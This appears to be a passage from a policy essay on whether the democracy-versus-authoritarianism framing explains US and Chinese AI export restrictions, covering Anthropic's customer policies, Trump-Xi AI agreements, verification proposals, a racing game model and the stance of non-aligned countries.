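In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies operated. Chhabra justified this by saying American companies have a duty to put national security first. He also testified that leadership in AI would determine whether democratic or authoritarian values set the world's standard. A company controlled by Beijing may have to share data with Chinese intelligence services, which is a specific reason to refuse it access to Claude.

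But Anthropic serves customers in the UAE, where companies could also have to obey their government. In the same week as the ban, Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round whose investors included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. WIRED had reported that July on a memo in which Amodei told staff that he was not thrilled about enriching dictators by taking Gulf money. He distinguished such investments from giving authoritarian governments control over chips and data centres. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that a state's regime type alone did not decide whether Anthropic would do business with it.

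### China's restrictions

China excludes others too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the restrictions cut supplies to other countries as well as the United States. In autumn 2025 China agreed to effectively end these controls and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Yet in September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

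In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but could still serve foreigners through websites and apps. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and promised that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

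Neither measure sorts countries by regime type. A foreign autocracy would need the same Chinese licences as a democracy, although officials could favour friendly countries when deciding on applications. China's restrictions suggest that a government can withhold technology without a democratic rationale, which weakens the claim that the frame causes exclusion. The restrictions also give Beijing something to trade. Chhabra warned that China wanted America's most advanced technology in return for licences to buy basic materials.

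### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Biden's dealings with China are evidence that the frame does not block cooperation. He used it, but his officials still held a first round of formal talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November he and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls this a modest accord, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

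Trump, who rarely speaks of defending democracy, has gone slightly further in arranging talks. In May 2026 he met Xi in Beijing, where they agreed to discuss AI safety protocols. To Vima found that even this agreement showed how fiercely the two powers compete. According to a more hopeful commentary published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting had put AI into "a more pragmatic framework". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two sides had held a first exchange by the time Xi visited Washington in September.

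*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts of the September commitments, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese write "AI". The commitments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Neither passage limits what anyone may build or mentions inspections. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) discusses a meeting that left the competition over technology unresolved.

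On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and China said only that AI should always be under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Those details matter because a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute would still count as involved.

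The new American chip rule took effect on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting. Restriction and cooperation can evidently happen at the same time, at least when the cooperation requires few concessions. It is harder to know whether China would have agreed to more in writing without the rule.

Other obstacles to cooperation are easier to document than the democracy-versus-authoritarianism frame. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In September 2026, both governments at first dismissed calls to slow AI down. Trump called fears of extinction a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help America. Both reactions come from rivalry, and two democracies that distrusted each other might have reacted the same way.

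The frame may have done more harm to cooperation between researchers. He and Heeks describe a hostile climate for joint work and cite the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Critics accused it of racial profiling, and some Chinese-American scientists considered leaving the country. But the initiative's official purpose was to catch spies, so even here talk of democracy is at most part of the cause.

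### Checking each other's promises

Some American and Chinese researchers still work together. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors, including Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two critics of AI race rhetoric. Shih and her co-authors look at how to turn broad aims into claims that another country could check. For example, a country could replace a promise to develop AI carefully, which is too vague to verify, with a promise to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

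They discuss three ways of checking such claims:

- Oversight relies on people, such as auditors with access to a company's records and staff.
- Proof relies on mathematics, which could let a developer show that a training run stayed within agreed limits without revealing the model.
- Infrastructure relies on equipment, such as monitoring devices in chips or data centres.

These methods could partly compensate for differences in regime type. A mathematical proof is equally valid wherever it comes from, whereas a whistleblower is much safer in a country with a free press. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. None of this work commits either government, but Washington and Beijing could fund the research before they trust each other enough to sign an agreement.

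### Bargaining over second place

Verification won't help if one side dislikes the deal itself. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up the throttling in return for a deal that slows both countries.

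The numbers in Katzke and Futerman's game show why both parts of this proposal matter. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose mutual restraint were worth only 2 to China because the deal froze it in second place. If *p* is the chance that the United States holds back, China can expect 2*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Racing is then better for China unless American restraint is certain, in which case the two options are equal.

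If American restrictions took 1 point from China whenever it raced, racing would earn it only *p*, and restraint would be better for any *p* above zero. But this works only if the restrictions end when China accepts the deal. If they continued, China would lose 1 point whatever it did, and racing would be better again. On these numbers, the export controls that Amodei wants to keep while seeking coordination with China would give China no reason to agree unless the US was willing to relax them in return, or to tighten them further if China refused.

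Defenders of an American lead answer that conceding too early wastes leverage. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advised Trump to preserve American leverage on technology and to judge the summit by whether China carried out its commitments, not by the number of new agreements. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States is well placed to make a deal, as he writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

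The events of 2026 fit this view, since China agreed to talks while it was behind. But the talks followed several alarming incidents with American AI agents, which may have done as much as China's lag to bring the two sides together. American leverage may also be shrinking, because a licence to buy chips is of little use in a negotiation if China does not want the chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind.

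Beall also illustrates how an offer from strength can sound in Beijing. When he remarked to a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who thinks cooperation was a stage in the Soviet Union's defeat will want more than a promise of safety in return for accepting American superiority.

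### Countries outside both camps

Most countries are not close partners of either the US or China, and their complaint differs from China's. Aditya Vashistha, who leads a global AI initiative at Cornell University, argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. A deal between Trump and Xi could make this worse, because it would set terms for people whom neither represents.

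In a review of 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks report a fear that other countries will have to choose sides and damage their relations with whichever power they reject. Many countries would rather not choose. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has sought cooperation on AI with both China and the United States. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, have been reluctant to fully support controls on Chinese companies. South Korea's chief AI adviser has also promoted "sovereign AI", built at home, to countries that distrust both powers.

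In 2020, supporters of a democratic alliance hoped to win over swing states such as Indonesia and Brazil. Both countries now need American licences for advanced chips because of what China might do with those chips. Meanwhile, Roytburg notes, Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A Brazilian company that cannot get American chips quickly has more reason to use that AI, which is the outcome that advocates of exporting American technology want to avoid.

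These countries' unity is easy to overstate. He and Heeks found little research on how people in poorer countries see the rivalry, so claims about what the "Global South" thinks often rest on the views of a few officials and academics. Some governments also gain from the rivalry. The UAE got better terms partly because Washington wanted to keep it away from China. A small country with no money or strategic value has much less to bargain with.

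### Which admissions would settle the charge

Researchers could separate the effects of regime type and alliance by looking at countries where only one of them changes. The UAE's access to American technology improved as its alliance with Washington grew stronger, while its regime stayed the same. Hungary may provide the opposite case. If it becomes a democracy again while remaining in NATO and the EU, and its access improves for that reason, regime type would matter. A change in any one country's access could have other causes, so researchers would need to compare changes in licences across many countries over several years, and the reasons officials gave at the time.

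Democracy is a pretext only when a government or company invokes it to exclude a rival but overlooks the same behavior in a friend. Evidence that regime type doesn't decide who is included is not enough to show this. The charge of pretext fits the Biden administration's support for G42 and, less clearly, Anthropic's treatment of Chinese and Gulf money, but not the Trump administration's chip rules, which officials openly defend on national security grounds.

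Applying the same conditions to friends and rivals would be strong evidence against the charge that exclusion has little to do with democracy. The United States came close to doing this in 2021, when it restricted Israeli spyware companies as well as Chinese surveillance firms for what they had done. It could do so again by suspending chip sales to a Gulf partner that used the chips to track dissidents, or by easing a restriction on China after inspectors confirmed a specific change in its conduct. The critics would be right if China made such a change and the United States eased nothing in return, while friendly autocracies kept buying chips with no conditions on repression.
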